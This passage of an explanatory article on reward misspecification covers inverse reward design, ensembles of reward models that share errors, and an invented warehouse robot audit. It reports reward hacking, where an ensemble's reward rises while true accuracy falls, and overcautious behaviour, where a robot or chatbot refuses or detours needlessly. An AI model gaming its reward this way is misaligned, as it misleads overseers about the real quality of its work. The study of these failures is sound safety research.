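probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a set of weights w is the true one:

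P(w | designer's reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × w · φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before seeing the designer's reward, and φ contains the feature totals that the robot collects in training when it follows that reward. Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without Z(w), weights that gave a high reward to every possible behaviour would look too likely.

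Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so the researchers either estimated it from a sample of rewards or treated the designer's reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour.

Now suppose the training environment has dirt and grass but no lava. The robot's lava total in φ is zero, so the lava weight has no effect on w · φ or Z(w). Each possible lava weight is therefore as likely as it was before, whatever value the designer wrote.

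A robot that knows it is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it, depending on how it chooses a route. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, a shortcut of 4 steps crosses one lava square, and a detour takes 8 steps. The lava square may be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. The shortcut scores −4 on average and the detour scores −8, so a robot that maximises the average score takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut scores −14, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour.

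Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how many runs entered a lava square.

In the first test, each terrain, including lava, had its own feature, but no lava had appeared in training. A robot that followed the designer's reward literally could drive through lava, while one that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning generally avoided it.

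The second test used two sensors that had always agreed in training, so the training environment gave no evidence about which one the reward should depend on. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious robot preferred the target, on which both sensors agreed.

The same problem arises if the detector and walkway sensor never disagree in the log. One possible reward puts the whole penalty on the detector, and another puts it all on the walkway sensor. For a person off the walkways, the two rewards give −10 and 0, and for an empty walkway they give 0 and −10. Worst-case planning uses −10 in both cases, so the robot avoids the person but also every empty walkway.

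A harder version of the test replaced the terrain features with 50 numerical readings for each square. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of the readings, the cautious robot still avoided lava well. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

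In worst-case planning, choosing the worst reward separately at each step was more reliable than choosing one for the whole route, because a limited sample of rewards may not contain one that is bad for every terrain. The resulting plan also depends on which situation is assigned a reward of zero. If it is always the starting square, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay there.

Excessive caution is the main drawback. If the unknown terrain in the shortcut example were a pot of gold worth 10 points, the robot would still take the detour and lose 14 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. The method in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) collects new environments in batches, asks a person which reward works best in each one, and plans cautiously while the answers are incomplete. It adapted quickly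 to unfamiliar features in grid worlds.

Designers can also provide better evidence from the start by writing a separate reward for each training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) combines these rewards by the same kind of inference. When people wrote separate rewards, they took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

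None of these methods can recover a property that is missing from every candidate reward. With only the walkway sensor, all the candidates ignore people off the walkways, so there is no difference between them on this point to make the robot more careful there.

### Why an ensemble can agree and still be wrong

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models. Engineers usually average their scores and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Five models that all use only the walkway sensor would each give a person off the walkways a score of about −0.01. All five would miss nearly the whole penalty, but their scores would agree almost perfectly, so engineers would see no warning.

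Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared and separate errors affect the average. If J models have one shared error and independent errors of their own, then

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1) / J

Suppose the shared error and each model's independent error both have a variance of 1. The average's error then has a variance of 1.2 with 5 models and 1.05 with 20. Adding more models cannot bring it below 1. The disagreement among the models does not depend on the shared error.

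They also prove that an auditor can't detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. If every model overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer were 2 points better. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as independent labels.

Searching for high scores makes the shared error worse. If errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the highest average score among K answers overstates that answer's quality by an expected amount of at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average's error. With 100 answers, this limit is 4.3 points for one model and 3.1 for 20, and adding more models can't lower it below 3.0.

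Outside evidence can be misleading too. If an auditor compares the ensemble with a single stronger model, that model's random errors look just like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks with independent errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

Ensembles have helped in experiments with language models, but they haven't eliminated reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that they reduced it, especially when their members had been pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Some forms of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble made training on school maths problems smoother, but eventually the ensemble's reward kept rising while true accuracy fell.

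*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models can reduce reward hacking when the average is close to the true reward on the original model's responses. This is consistent with the other results, because if the reward models all have the same error, their average is no closer to the true reward than they are.

An agent's own uncertainty can be a poor guide to when it needs help, for a similar reason. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent with the usual training ask an expert agent to choose its next move. When the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when passing a misplaced coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

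To find out why, they trained separate helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. A helper given the full image had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's internal features had it ask 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features did not represent the coin, so a misplaced coin could not make it uncertain. A robot whose features omit people would have the same difficulty asking for help at the right moment.

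### An audit record for the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse engineers add the 95% detector, keep the walkway sensor, and add 200 staged examples of people off the walkways to the training data. The auditor counts a failure whenever the function deducts less than 5 points for a person within a metre. The figures for the repaired function are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Entry | Record |
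|---|---|
| Safety property | Person within a metre of the robot's outer edge, labelled from ceiling cameras |
| Proxy | Robot on a marked walkway |
| Discordant cases in the log | 20 empty walkways, 8 people off the walkways |
| Paired effects before repair | Person: 0 on and off the walkways. Walkway: −9.89 with and without a person |
| Failure rate before repair | 80 in 100,000 states |
| Repair | Detector and staged cases added, walkway sensor kept |
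| Paired effects after repair | Person: −1.6 on a walkway, −9.5 off. Walkway: −0.4 with a person, −8.3 without |
| Test after repair | 25 failures with 500 new staged people off the walkways, none in 30,000 other states |
| Failure rate after repair | About 4 in 100,000 states |
| Retest after policy retraining | About 80 in 100,000 states |

Adding a person to a walkway changes the score only slightly, but this isn't dangerous because the function already deducts 8.3 points for an empty walkway. That deduction shows that the function still relies on the proxy, and the record should include the engineers' decision to keep it as a backup.

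The estimate of 4 failures in 100,000 comes from multiplying a miss rate of 5% by the logged frequency of 0.08%. The miss rate could be as high as about 7% and the frequency as high as 0.16%, which would give 11 failures in 100,000. The 3/n limit allows up to 10 more in 100,000 from the other states. The record should include these limits as well as the estimate.

The last row shows why the auditor has to repeat the test. Suppose the retrained robot finds a shortcut behind some parked trolleys, where the detector misses one person in five. The function therefore underestimates the danger there and scores the route too highly. The robot now spends 0.4% of its time near people off the walkways, and the function fails in 20% of those states. That gives 80 failures in 100,000 states, as many as before the repair, even though the function has not changed since then.

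### Release, restricted use or refusal

The engineers should agree on an acceptable failure rate before the test, preferably expressed as a number of events. If the robot passes through 10,000 independent states a week, 80 failures in 100,000 means eight missed people a week, while 4 in 100,000 means one missed person every two and a half weeks.

Release is justified if the upper limit on the failure rate, measured on states that the final policy visits, is below the agreed rate. The function should also respond to the property whether or not the proxy is present, and a review of incidents and unlabelled footage should have found no important hazards missing from the list. A low average error does not make up for failing any of these conditions.

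Restricted use is reasonable when the remaining failures occur in known conditions that the operator can exclude or make harmless. The warehouse operator could close the trolley shortcut, limit the robot's speed, and fit an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the detector or the learned function. The auditor would then have to test the restricted system, because closing one route may send the robot along another. Some restrictions would make things worse. For instance, keeping the robot off the walkways during working hours would send it to the part of the floor where it fails to detect people.

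The engineers should refuse to use the function if its features can't express an important safety property and no independent safeguard covers the gap. They should also refuse if nobody can obtain enough discordant cases to measure a failure that could seriously injure someone. Based on the record above, they should not release the retrained policy in its present form, and the original function should not control a robot near people.

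The two kinds of error affect different people. When the robot avoids an empty walkway, the operator loses time, but when it misses a person, a worker may be injured. An operator who sets the acceptable failure rate alone can therefore save money by putting others at risk, so the staff who share the floor should have a say in the limit and be able to stop the robot. For a chatbot, an unnecessary refusal mainly affects the user, while a harmful answer may injure someone who never used the system and had no chance to object.
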